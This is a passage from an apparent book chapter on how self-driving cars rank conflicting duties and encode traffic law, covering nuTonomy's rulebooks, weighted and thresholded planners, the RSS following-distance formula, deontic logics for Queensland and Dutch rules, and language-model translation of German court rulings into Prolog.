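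Particularism is compatible with some kinds of explicit rules. Context might change the force of a reason in regular ways that people could write down, as generalists argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Some particularists answer that no finite set of principles could explain every moral truth, but a car's designers need only enough principles for driving. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) treats reasons as defeasible rules and allows one consideration to cancel another's force without outweighing it. A programmer could use such a rule to cancel the duty to stay in lane when an ambulance needs to pass. The learning software that Dovier and colleagues use can also produce rules with exceptions, so a successor to GenEth might learn the ambulance rule from verdicts.

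## Rulebooks for ranking a car's duties

GenEth compares two actions at a time, using scores assigned by hand. A self-driving car chooses among a great many trajectories several times a second, so its planner needs a ranking it can compute from the trajectories themselves. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to specify such a ranking, called a rulebook. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and used rulebooks to specify how nuTonomy's cars should behave.

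### Scoring violations

A rule in a rulebook is a function that takes a possible outcome and returns a number. The number is zero if the outcome fully complies with the rule, and it grows as the violation gets worse. An outcome includes the paths of the car and everyone else on the road.

For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the simplest score is 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Censi and colleagues consider this of little use because, once the car has a good reason to break the limit, going much faster or speeding for longer doesn't make the score any worse. They suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess in km/h. With the second method, two seconds at up to 50 km/h would score 10, and two seconds at up to 65 km/h would score 40.

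A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a partial ranking. One rule may rank above another, the two may share a rank, or the rulebook may leave them unranked against each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if it meets this condition:

```
For every rule r on which x scores worse than y,
there is a rule ranked above r on which x scores better than y.
```

If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. When every rule ranks above or below every other rule, the result is a lexicographic order, like the one used to choose a landing site for the uncrewed aircraft.

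A rulebook treats no outcome as infeasible, so even a fatal collision only gets a bad score. Censi and colleagues reason that a moving car has to do something, so if every outcome is terrible, it should choose the least terrible one. Any finite list of trajectories contains at least one that no other beats, so the planner always has a trajectory to choose. A planner that discards every trajectory that breaks a rule has none left when all of them do, which was the problem with double effect in the bridge case.

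### Four ways past an obstacle

In their worked example, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the planner considers four trajectories. Trajectory a leads up to the obstacle and stops there. Trajectory b squeezes past without leaving the lane. Trajectories c and d both cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, but d takes a longer way round. Four rules score them, with 1 for a violation:

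| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance both come in between, and the rulebook leaves them unranked against each other.

Trajectory b beats a because it does worse only on path length and does better on blockage, which ranks higher. Trajectories c and d also do worse than a on lane keeping, but blockage outranks that too, so both beat a. Trajectory c beats d because they differ only in length and c is shorter.

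The remaining pairs are b and c, and b and d. Trajectory b does worse than c on clearance, and c does worse than b on lane keeping. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either of these, and b and c tie on it, so neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. The same reasoning applies to b and d, so two of the six pairs are incomparable.

Incomparable does not mean equally good. If b were exactly as good as both c and d, then c and d would be equally good, and they aren't. The planner may choose b or c, since no option is better than either. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because it lets rulebook writers leave open the details they don't care about.

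Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance determines the choice. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues ran the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle ahead, and the planner made the expected choice under each ranking.

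### What a manufacturer may add

Censi and colleagues allow three ways to refine a rulebook:

- **Priority refinement:** rank two rules that had no ranking between them.
- **Aggregation:** merge two rules of the same rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- **Augmentation:** add a new rule below all the others.

They prove that these operations preserve every strict preference between outcomes in the original rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers add to it using only these operations. A manufacturer could then decide between b and c, but could never make the car prefer stopping behind the obstacle to driving past it.

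The guarantee is less useful when an important rule is added late. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each region adds local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. If the international version already included path length, the local rule would have to go beneath it, and the car would use the wrong side of the road whenever that was shorter. The international version would therefore have to leave out every rule less important than one that some region might need to add. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes how the existing rules measure violations. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the required clearance from local driving data, which could change the car's preferences even if the ranking stayed the same.

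### Harm and fault

Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. If a rule only forbade collisions, braking would not improve the car's score once a collision was certain. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the impact speed cuts the score to roughly a quarter.

This choice of measure has moral consequences. Suppose the energy transferred is proportional to the square of the speed, and the rule adds it up for everyone the car hits. Hitting one person at 40 km/h then scores 1,600, while hitting two people at 25 km/h scores 1,250, so the car would hit the two people. That may well be right, since slower impacts are less likely to kill, but someone who thinks the number of victims matters most would disagree. The measure also treats a child and a healthy adult alike, although the same energy would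 probably injure the child more.

Censi and colleagues' other example concerns liability. A car cannot stop in time for an obstacle in its lane and can avoid it only by crossing a double line into an oncoming vehicle. One rule covers collisions in which the car would be at fault, and another covers collisions that others cause. If the first rule ranks higher, the car stays in its lane.

To test this, they gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at up to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. The score for a collision was the car's expected speed on impact. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it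 more distance to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

The fault ranking therefore made the car accept a faster crash. Taken literally, it ranks an at-fault bump at walking pace as worse than a crash at any speed that somebody else causes. A manufacturer that has to pay for at-fault crashes has reason to prefer this ranking, but its passengers may not. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their sketch of a full rulebook, so the result would depend on whether designers used fault to rank crashes that injure people or only those that damage vehicles. The planner also needs a definition of fault that it can apply instantly, such as the one in responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal model of safe driving and blame.

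Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, drawn up after an informed public debate, to set the priorities for safety and liability, rather than leaving these choices to engineers. The public could have many rules to debate. nuTonomy's own code had about 15, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

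### When a millimetre decides

The main objection to a complete ranking is that the smallest gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules. One trajectory scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one, and another scores 3.006 and 2. The first wins because its score on the higher rule is lower. If the higher rule measured shortfall in clearance and the lower one measured distance driven outside the lane, both in metres, the car would drive an extra 98 metres outside its lane to gain one millimetre of clearance. A car's sensors can't measure clearance that precisely, so random error would often determine which trajectory the car chose.

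Risk causes a similar problem. If the top rule scored the probability of hitting someone, staying parked would usually be the best option, and no amount of progress could justify setting off.

Some rankings should be this strict, since hardly anyone thinks any gain in passenger comfort could justify running a person over. The objection is strongest when the car would violate the higher rule only slightly, or when the two rules are close in importance. In those cases, engineers can soften the ranking with thresholds, weights or groups of rules.

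### Thresholds

Halder and colleagues divide the range of each score into intervals and treat all scores within an interval as equal. Driving 0.5 km/h over the speed limit could then count the same as driving 1 km/h over, while driving 10 km/h over would still count as worse.

In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The scores are interval numbers, and lower is better:

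| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without fully returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass with the most progress, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision score, plus 4 times the progress score, plus the lane score. The progress score is at most 6 and the lane score at most 3, so their weighted terms add at most 27 and can never outweigh a collision. Ordinary optimisation software can therefore minimise a single number and still follow the ranking.

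Grouping scores into intervals can reverse a ranking. The third trajectory makes slightly more progress than the second, so it would rank higher on the exact scores. With intervals, the two tie on progress, and the second ranks higher because of the lane rule. The method is meant to do this, but tiny differences still matter at the edge of every interval. If a boundary fell between 3.005 and 3.006, a difference of one millimetre would again determine the ranking. Narrower intervals follow the strict ranking more closely but make the planner more sensitive to tiny differences. Someone has to choose the boundaries, and Halder and colleagues set the range for most of their rules by hand.

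They wrote 12 driving rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time, and tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner found a trajectory in 0.38 seconds on average. The standard method, which optimises one rule at a time starting with the highest-ranked, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods worked, their solutions were almost equally good.

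In one simulation the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when another driver cut in. The rule about ambulances ranked above the one about lanes, so the car could leave its lane without a special exception. But planning took 0.38 seconds on a powerful workstation, which is still too slow for a moving car because the planner was supposed to replan every 0.2 seconds. Halder and colleagues plan to test the method in the real world.

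### Weights

Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums only among rules of the same rank. In one of their experiments, a car has to change lanes before a junction, but a stopped vehicle delays it. One score penalises changing lanes close to the junction, and the other penalises sharp turns. If the weight on turning is zero, the car should change lanes as early as possible, however sharply it has to turn. With a positive weight, it can change lanes later to turn more gently. To set that weight, somebody has to decide how many metres are worth a given change of direction, which most people would find harder to judge than a ranking.

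Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) also use weights to separate the ranks, in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Most of them work at TORC Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. Their planner has four tiers: safety (weight 100,000,000), regulation (100,000), comfort (100) and efficiency (1). It squares each violation, multiplies the square by the tier's weight and minimises the sum of the results. They describe this as a bias towards the higher tiers, not a guarantee, because a large enough gain on a lower tier can outweigh a violation on a higher one.

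Squaring makes the penalty for a small violation very small. The safety tier includes a distance of 3 metres from other road users, measured between centres, and the regulation tier includes the speed limit. By the printed formulas, coming about 5 millimetres inside that distance carries the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 1 metre per second. Few people would mind the car giving up 5 millimetres to avoid speeding, so the weights do resolve the objection about tiny gains. But this equivalence is partly accidental, because the planner measures one violation in square metres and the other in metres per second. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not deliberately balance the different units.

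The planner is fast enough for a workstation simulation that replans ten times a second. With a time limit on the solver, it took a median of 28 milliseconds and never more than 104. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested it in 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded driving and about 92% for two other planners. When they gave all four tiers the same weight, the shortfall against the replay grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all the weights equally to the highest value didn't help, so the better compliance seems to come from the ranking itself.

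However, compliance fell by 2.9 points on avoiding surfaces that a car can't drive on, by 2.3 on the speed limit and by 2.1 on staying on the drivable surface. Gains elsewhere, such as 2.6 points on following distance, made up for these losses in the average. Because the average is unweighted, a better following distance can offset leaving the road, which doesn't reflect the priorities that the planner was built to follow. The planner also had no terms for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks.

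One clear benefit of a rulebook is that it records at every step how far the car departed from each rule in the planner, so an investigator can find out which rules were overridden.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, examines when a weighted sum picks exactly the same trajectory as a strict ranking. It covers convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class that driving fits only approximately. If the sum uses squared violations, no finite weights give an exact match when obeying a rule forces the car to give up some performance. With unsquared violations, finite weights can give an exact match, and they need not be far apart. In nine of the eleven kinds of traffic scene for which the researchers could calculate weights, the best weights were nearly equal.

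But the right weights change with the situation. In one episode, checked every tenth of a second, the typical set of weights was invalid by the next step. A planner can follow the ranking exactly by solving one optimisation problem for each level and one more for performance, but that takes longer.

### Groups of rules and what people prefer

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) writes 19 driving rules as formulas and sorts them into seven groups. There are more than 10^35 ways to rank 19 rules, and most would be hard to justify. With groups, people still have to decide, for example, that avoiding collisions comes before passenger comfort, but they don't have to rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. Rules of equal rank cannot override one another, so grouping also limits how often a tiny gain on one rule can outweigh a large loss on another. Priority between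 groups is still strict, and two trajectories may be incomparable if each does better on a different rule within a group.

Chang and colleagues' ranking put safety-critical rules first, followed by rules about staying on the correct part of the road. They compared it with an existing set of human judgments, in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the human preference about 81% of the time, and a machine-learning model trained on such choices reached 82%. The typical person in the study agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, so neither method had much room to improve.

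Some of the disagreements were about responsibility. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving or changing lanes to restore the clearance above keeping course, but most people wanted the car to keep its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause, as nuTonomy's engineers had done for collisions. People seem to care about fault even when nobody gets hit, which gives the at-fault ranking some support beyond the manufacturer's interests.

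Choosing the best order of groups separately for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. However, Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen each order using the same judgments they scored it against, so the real gain is probably smaller. Agreement also depended on how the rules were defined. When Chang and colleagues kept the same ranking but checked only whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs and its agreement fell to 79%.

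### Motional and tests for any driver

Work on rulebooks continued at Motional, the joint venture between Aptiv and Hyundai that succeeded nuTonomy. Researchers from Motional and Boston University wrote *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021). One of them, Emilio Frazzoli, had helped develop the original rulebook. The paper makes all rules comparable, so for any two rules, either one ranks higher or they share a rank. Its controller first tries to obey every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes rules according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as possible. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the lane, the car may leave its lane or drop below the minimum speed to avoid a collision.

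Xiao and colleagues' framework also lets whoever defines a rule decide how to combine violations involving several people. That person can add up the scores for each pedestrian or keep only the worst one. This is a moral choice, because if only the worst score counts, passing too close to five people is no worse than passing equally close to one.

Xiao and colleagues also proposed a pass/fail test. A trajectory fails if the software can find another one that the car could have driven and that violates the ranked rules less. A car in an unavoidable crash can still pass if the software finds no better trajectory. The test requires only the trajectory, so a regulator could apply it to a neural network that contains no readable rules. They demonstrated the method in case studies, which do not show how Motional's cars choose their trajectories today.

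Chang and colleagues similarly used their rulebook to examine two driving programs that had not been built around it. One followed a given path with a simple controller, and the other was trained to drive with reinforcement learning. They ran both in 200 ordinary simulated scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports, while a search program varied the conditions to provoke violations.

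Each rule's weight in the severity score is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In a small example with a collision rule, one rule beneath it and two equal rules at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision counts for more than all the other violations together. In the near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the path-following program broke at least one rule in 99% of runs and the trained one in 97%. Their average severity differed much more, at 0.47 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the path-following program had broken more rules or more important ones.

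## Traffic law written in logic

A rulebook specifies which rule gives way in a conflict, but a planner must also check whether a trajectory complies with each rule. Traffic law makes this difficult because legislators wrote it for people. German road traffic regulations require drivers, as a rule, to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if it brakes suddenly. A car's software needs that distance in metres at every moment, and somebody has to decide when "as a rule" allows an exception.

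### From the regulations to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues turned this duty and other German motorway rules into formulas in 2020. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) divides that project into four steps: extracting the rules from the legal text, making them concrete, defining the predicates and assembling the formulas. Making the rules concrete takes the most legal judgment. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), Maierhofer and colleagues drew on court rulings and on a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. They also worked with legal experts to keep their rules consistent with case law.

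Their formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators for time, so a formula is true or false of a stretch of driving and not just of one moment. ALWAYS means at every moment from now on, and EVENTUALLY means at some later moment. A duty to stop at a red light could read "ALWAYS, if the light is red, EVENTUALLY the car stops before the junction". This rule sets no deadline. Metric temporal logic, which Maierhofer and colleagues used, adds time limits, such as EVENTUALLY within 5 seconds. Other operators refer to the past, such as ONCE, which means at some earlier moment.

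In simplified form, the rule on following distance is:

```
ALWAYS
  IF    vehicle B is in front of the car in the same lane
  AND   NOT (ONCE in the last c seconds, B cut in)
  THEN  the car keeps a safe distance from B
```

The condition about cutting in gives the car time to drop back after another driver pulls in front of it. Suppose c is 3 seconds, the safe distance is 40 metres, and B cuts in 25 metres ahead. The car complies if it has widened the gap to 40 metres when the 3 seconds end. If the gap is only 38 metres, the part after ALWAYS is false at that moment, so the formula is false for the whole drive. The regulations don't give a value for c, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one.

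Signal temporal logic, which Halder and colleagues used for their ranked rules, also measures how well a drive complies with a rule. In this example, the score at each moment would be the actual gap minus the required gap, and ALWAYS takes the lowest score, −2 metres. A planner can use such scores as a rulebook does. Gressenbuch and Althoff instead trained a neural network on the scores of nearby vehicles to predict which drivers were about to break a rule.

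A program can check whether a planned trajectory or a recorded drive satisfies a formula. Rizaldi and colleagues also proved that their checking program was correct, using Isabelle, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. As with Catala, the proof covers the program but not the interpretation of the law behind it.

### How many metres are safe

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a general definition in 2017 as part of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They derive the gap from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then starts to brake. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is:

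```
gap = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, t is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. After the response time, the rear car brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at b_f at most. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, so it covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the required gap falls to about 36.3 metres.

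The formula doesn't specify which braking figure to use. The table shows the effects of different choices. The third column assumes that the rear car actually brakes at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, and the last column assumes a steady stream of 5-metre cars, all at the minimum gap.

| Assumed rear braking | Required gap | Impact speed if the car manages only 4 m/s² | Cars per hour in one lane |
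|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | no collision | 1,170 |
| 5 m/s² | 44.4 m | 35 km/h | 1,460 |
| 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 46 km/h | 1,740 |
| 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 56 km/h | 2,300 |

An engineer who chooses 6 rather than 4 fits about 50% more cars into the lane but accepts a serious crash if the brakes or the road are worse than expected. Like the braking figure in the crossing rule, this choice affects other people's risk, and it also affects blame. Under RSS, a car that is too close must brake as the model prescribes, and if it does, it is not at fault for a crash. At 40 metres, the car is already too close under the first assumption but safe under the third.

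The German rule of thumb gives 36 metres at 72 km/h, almost exactly the RSS gap for braking at 6 m/s². The two figures match mostly because of the speed chosen. At 36 m/s, or about 130 km/h, the rule of thumb gives 65 metres and RSS gives 76 under the same assumptions. An engineer who wants the car to obey German courts and never hit anyone from behind would have to use the larger figure at each speed. Even that gap would be too short if the front car hit a wall and stopped in far less than 25 metres.

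Others take their thresholds from what drivers do. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor by Yu and colleagues that uses hundreds of recorded lane changes to set how far sideways a vehicle must move before it counts as interfering with others. They also report that McLachlan and colleagues allow cars 5% over the speed limit, to match police enforcement. Such thresholds help a car fit in with traffic, and courts consider what is normal when they decide what is reasonable. But common behaviour can be illegal. For example, a car that learned its following distance from drivers on a busy motorway would probably follow too closely.

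### Overtaking in Queensland

Temporal logic is good at describing when things happen but has no built-in way to let one rule defeat another. Defeasible deontic logic does. Rule 140 in the Australian state of Queensland forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of any approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, wrote it as two rules and a priority:

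```
r140:     =>  F(overtake)
r140exc:  clear view of approaching traffic AND can safely overtake
          =>  P(overtake)
r140exc outranks r140
```

The first rule has no conditions, so the ban applies unless the program can establish both conditions of the second. If a lorry blocks the camera, the program cannot establish a clear view, and the ban still applies. Missing information therefore prevents overtaking, but only because Queensland's legislators made the ban the default. In a jurisdiction that allowed overtaking unless it was dangerous, the same blocked camera would leave the car free to overtake.

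These lines largely copy the rule's wording, including its vague phrases. Most of the work was deciding when "can safely overtake" is true. The researchers wrote 694 database queries by hand to cover all the overtaking rules. These queries retrieve speeds, positions and road markings, and compare them with thresholds from traffic research.

The program takes a snapshot of the scene every 0.05 seconds and checks each one separately. In one simulated manoeuvre lasting 11.1 seconds, it found a breach in one of the 222 snapshots, when the car had not allowed for an approaching vehicle, so it classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal. A court might also find the manoeuvre illegal, but a sensor error lasting a twentieth of a second would produce the same result.

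To test the system, Bhuiyan and colleagues showed videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres to 24 ordinary drivers and 8 driver trainers, who judged whether each was legal. In clear cases the car was well inside or well outside the program's thresholds, and in borderline cases it was close to one. If the program required a 10-metre gap, for example, a gap of 1 or 20 metres was clear and a gap of 9 or 11 was borderline. On average, participants' judgments matched the program's about 85% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones. The raw counts give slightly different figures of 83% for clear cases (27 disagreements in 160 judgments) and 60% for borderline ones (95 in 240).

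The researchers regard agreement near 50% as a sign that the borderline cases were borderline, but it may also mean that the threshold is in the wrong place. If drivers thought that gaps of 9 and 11 metres were both legal, they would agree with the program about every 11-metre gap and disagree about every 9-metre gap, which gives 50% agreement in an even mix. The clear cases show only that the right threshold probably lies between the extremes.

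Drivers' judgements of the law may also be unreliable. Some participants, including trainers, rejected a manoeuvre because the car overtook on the left, although this was legal in that case. Bhuiyan and colleagues do not report having a lawyer check the formalisation, so where the program and the participants disagreed, the comparison cannot show which was right.

*Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer account of what seems to be the same experiment and adds that the method does not run in real time. It also cites Witt and colleagues, who found that coders formalising the same legal text produced very different versions, though they agreed much more when they shared naming conventions and a method. Two manufacturers who each formalised Rule 140 carefully might therefore build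 cars that overtake in different circumstances.

### Duties that begin with a breach

Some duties matter only after something has gone wrong. A car must not hit anyone, but if it does, it must stop. On a motorway, where drivers normally must not stop, this simple pair of duties causes trouble for textbook deontic logic. Write c for "the car collides" and s for "the car stops":

```
1.  O(not c)              The car must not collide.
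2.  O(if not c, not s)    It must not stop if it has not collided.
3.  if c, O(s)            If it collides, it must stop.
4.  c                     It has collided.
```

In textbook deontic logic, O(A) and O(if A, B) together give O(B). Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O(not s), while lines 3 and 4 give O(s). The car must both stop and not stop, which is a contradiction in this logic, although a driver would find all four statements sensible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963.

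Rewriting line 3 as O(if c, s) removes the contradiction but creates a worse problem. In ordinary logic, "if c, s" is true whenever c is false, so the new line follows from line 1 alone and adds nothing. By the same reasoning, line 1 also implies O(if c, the car drives away). This happens because the logic defines something as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, where everyone meets all their duties. Ideal worlds contain no collisions, so this definition can't determine what to do after one.

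Defeasible deontic logic can avoid this in two ways. First, the ban on stopping can be a default that the duty to stop defeats, as with Rule 140. Second, the rules can use an operator that Governatori and Rotolo introduced in 2006 to arrange duties in a chain, such as "do not collide; failing that, stop; failing that, report the collision". The program starts with the first duty and moves to the next only when the facts show a breach. The breach stays on record, so stopping does not make the collision acceptable. Bhuiyan and colleagues include this operator in their logic, but the overtaking rules they print do not use it.

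A chain of this kind covers only part of the law on collisions, because a driver who did nothing wrong usually has to stop too. The programmer needs a second rule that is triggered by the collision itself, whether or not anyone broke the law.

In temporal logic, once a car has hit something, "ALWAYS not collide" is false of the whole drive, whatever the car does next. The programmer can add a separate formula, "ALWAYS, if the car collides, EVENTUALLY within 5 seconds it is stationary". This works if the planner scores the two formulas separately, as a rulebook does, but not if it discards every trajectory that breaks a formula.

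*Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, combines time, obligation and exceptions in one logic. The logic also allows the person in charge of an event to differ from whoever carries it out. This is useful for driverless cars, where a machine may perform the manoeuvre but a person or company has to answer for it.

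### Dutch traffic law as a test case

How much of this logic a car needs depends on what traffic law is like. Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, examined the Dutch traffic rules in 2017 and found them easier to formalise than most law. They are fairly short, change slowly and are mostly concrete, because people who meet at a junction have to coordinate at once and can't reason from first principles.

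The regulations include their own priorities. Traffic signs override the general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, traffic lights override signs about giving way, and an authorised official's instructions override everything else. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. General legal principles settle many of the remaining conflicts. A statute overrides a lower regulation, and a specific rule overrides a general one. For example, the rule that a driver on an unpaved road must give way to drivers on a paved one overrides the general rule that drivers must give way to traffic from the right. A programmer could write nearly all of this as ranked defeasible rules.

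Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act is much harder to write in logic. It forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or to impede traffic. Prakken pointed out that it covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and also creates an unwritten exception to every specific rule when following it would cause danger. To apply Article 5 properly, a program would have to check before following any rule whether doing so was dangerous in the circumstances.

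Driving too cautiously can also be illegal. Police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Prakken thought that this would have breached Article 5 in the Netherlands. The speed limit would be no defence, because it forbids driving faster but does not permit every slower speed.

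Other provisions are clear to people but hard for a car to apply. Drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, so the car must recognise a way of walking from its sensor data. Drivers must also stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably, so someone must choose a braking rate, as with the crossing rule.

Prakken then considered how to build a car that obeys such law. It could reason with explicit rules as it drives, using the methods researchers had developed for exceptions, arguments and past cases. But Prakken noted that a car's situation differs from a court's, because the car has no opponent to argue with, most of its cases are routine, and it judges its own next action rather than somebody's past conduct. Its main task is to behave legally, not to justify its actions. Prakken therefore thought that a learned system that people cannot interpret might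 be less of a problem in a car than in legal work, and that a log of the car's internal actions might be enough if a court later wanted an explanation.

Such a log might satisfy a court, but it would not help a regulator who must approve the car before it goes on sale.

Designers also have to decide whether the car must always follow the rules or only take them into account. Illegal driving is sometimes socially acceptable, such as keeping up with a queue of cars that are all slightly over the limit, or crossing a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken argued that legal rules should be one influence on the car among several, though its designers would still need to specify what the law requires. This allows for some sensible exceptions, but it also gives the manufacturer a say in which laws the car may break. A framework by Manas and Paschke makes more of that decision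 visible. It stores exceptions, such as permission to cross a solid line carefully to pass a stalled vehicle, in layers above each base rule and records which exception justified a departure from the rule.

### Letting a language model write the rules

In their survey, Manas and colleagues found that most projects had formalised only part of the law, such as the rules for motorways or simple junctions. Automatically translating the law into logic might help to cover the rest.

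In September 2026, Zin and colleagues tested this on 20 rules about the solid white line, all drawn from German court decisions. They used the language model GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best models by then. Their prompt has four stages. The model first identifies who is doing what, under what conditions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it. Next, it describes the road scene in ordinary language, including facts that the rule takes for granted. It then translates the result into predicates and finally writes Prolog code with a short explanation.

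The second stage matters because courts leave much unstated. One rule forbids drivers from overtaking in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line. The model added to the Prolog rule the conditions that the road has at least two lanes and that the line separates traffic in opposite directions. The ban therefore applies only to overtaking across that line.

The four-stage prompt translated 15 of 20 rules correctly. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples translated 12 correctly, or 11 when people had first rewritten the rules in more controlled English. On the original wording, the four-stage prompt got four rules right that the simpler prompt got wrong, and got one wrong that the simpler prompt got right, which is too small a difference to prove much. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing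 the line. None of the translations connected the narrow lane to the ban.

The model also had trouble with time and priority. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no end, and it did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority. A programmer would have to add the time limits and priorities by hand.

Zin and colleagues describe the people who graded the translations as human experts but do not identify them as lawyers. The grading standard was also limited. Two of the rules that counted as correct require a "sufficient distance" from other road users and allow drivers to cross the line only "in exceptional cases". The model often turned such phrases into predicates like "safe distance", with no number attached. This is faithful to the text, but a car could not use it until someone chose a distance in metres, a step for which Maierhofer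 and colleagues had consulted legal experts. Automatic translation saves work on the logical structure, but people still have to make the most contestable choices.

### The Highway Code as a training signal

Rules can also be used to train a neural driving model without being built into it. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, November 2026) describes a neural network that takes a camera image and some text, and outputs steering and throttle. The network first learned to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. In a second round of training, it proposed four actions for each scene, and a symbolic system predicted where each would lead and scored it against three checks based on the British Highway Code. The network was rewarded for passing the checks and penalised for straying from the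 automated driver's actions.

The checks cover speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. For following distance, the program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, which represent traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. Oddly, this means that if ice multiplied the distance by 4 and fog by 2, a road with both would need no more distance than a road with ice alone. A separate vision model, which does not change during training, decides whether predicates such as "wet road" hold.

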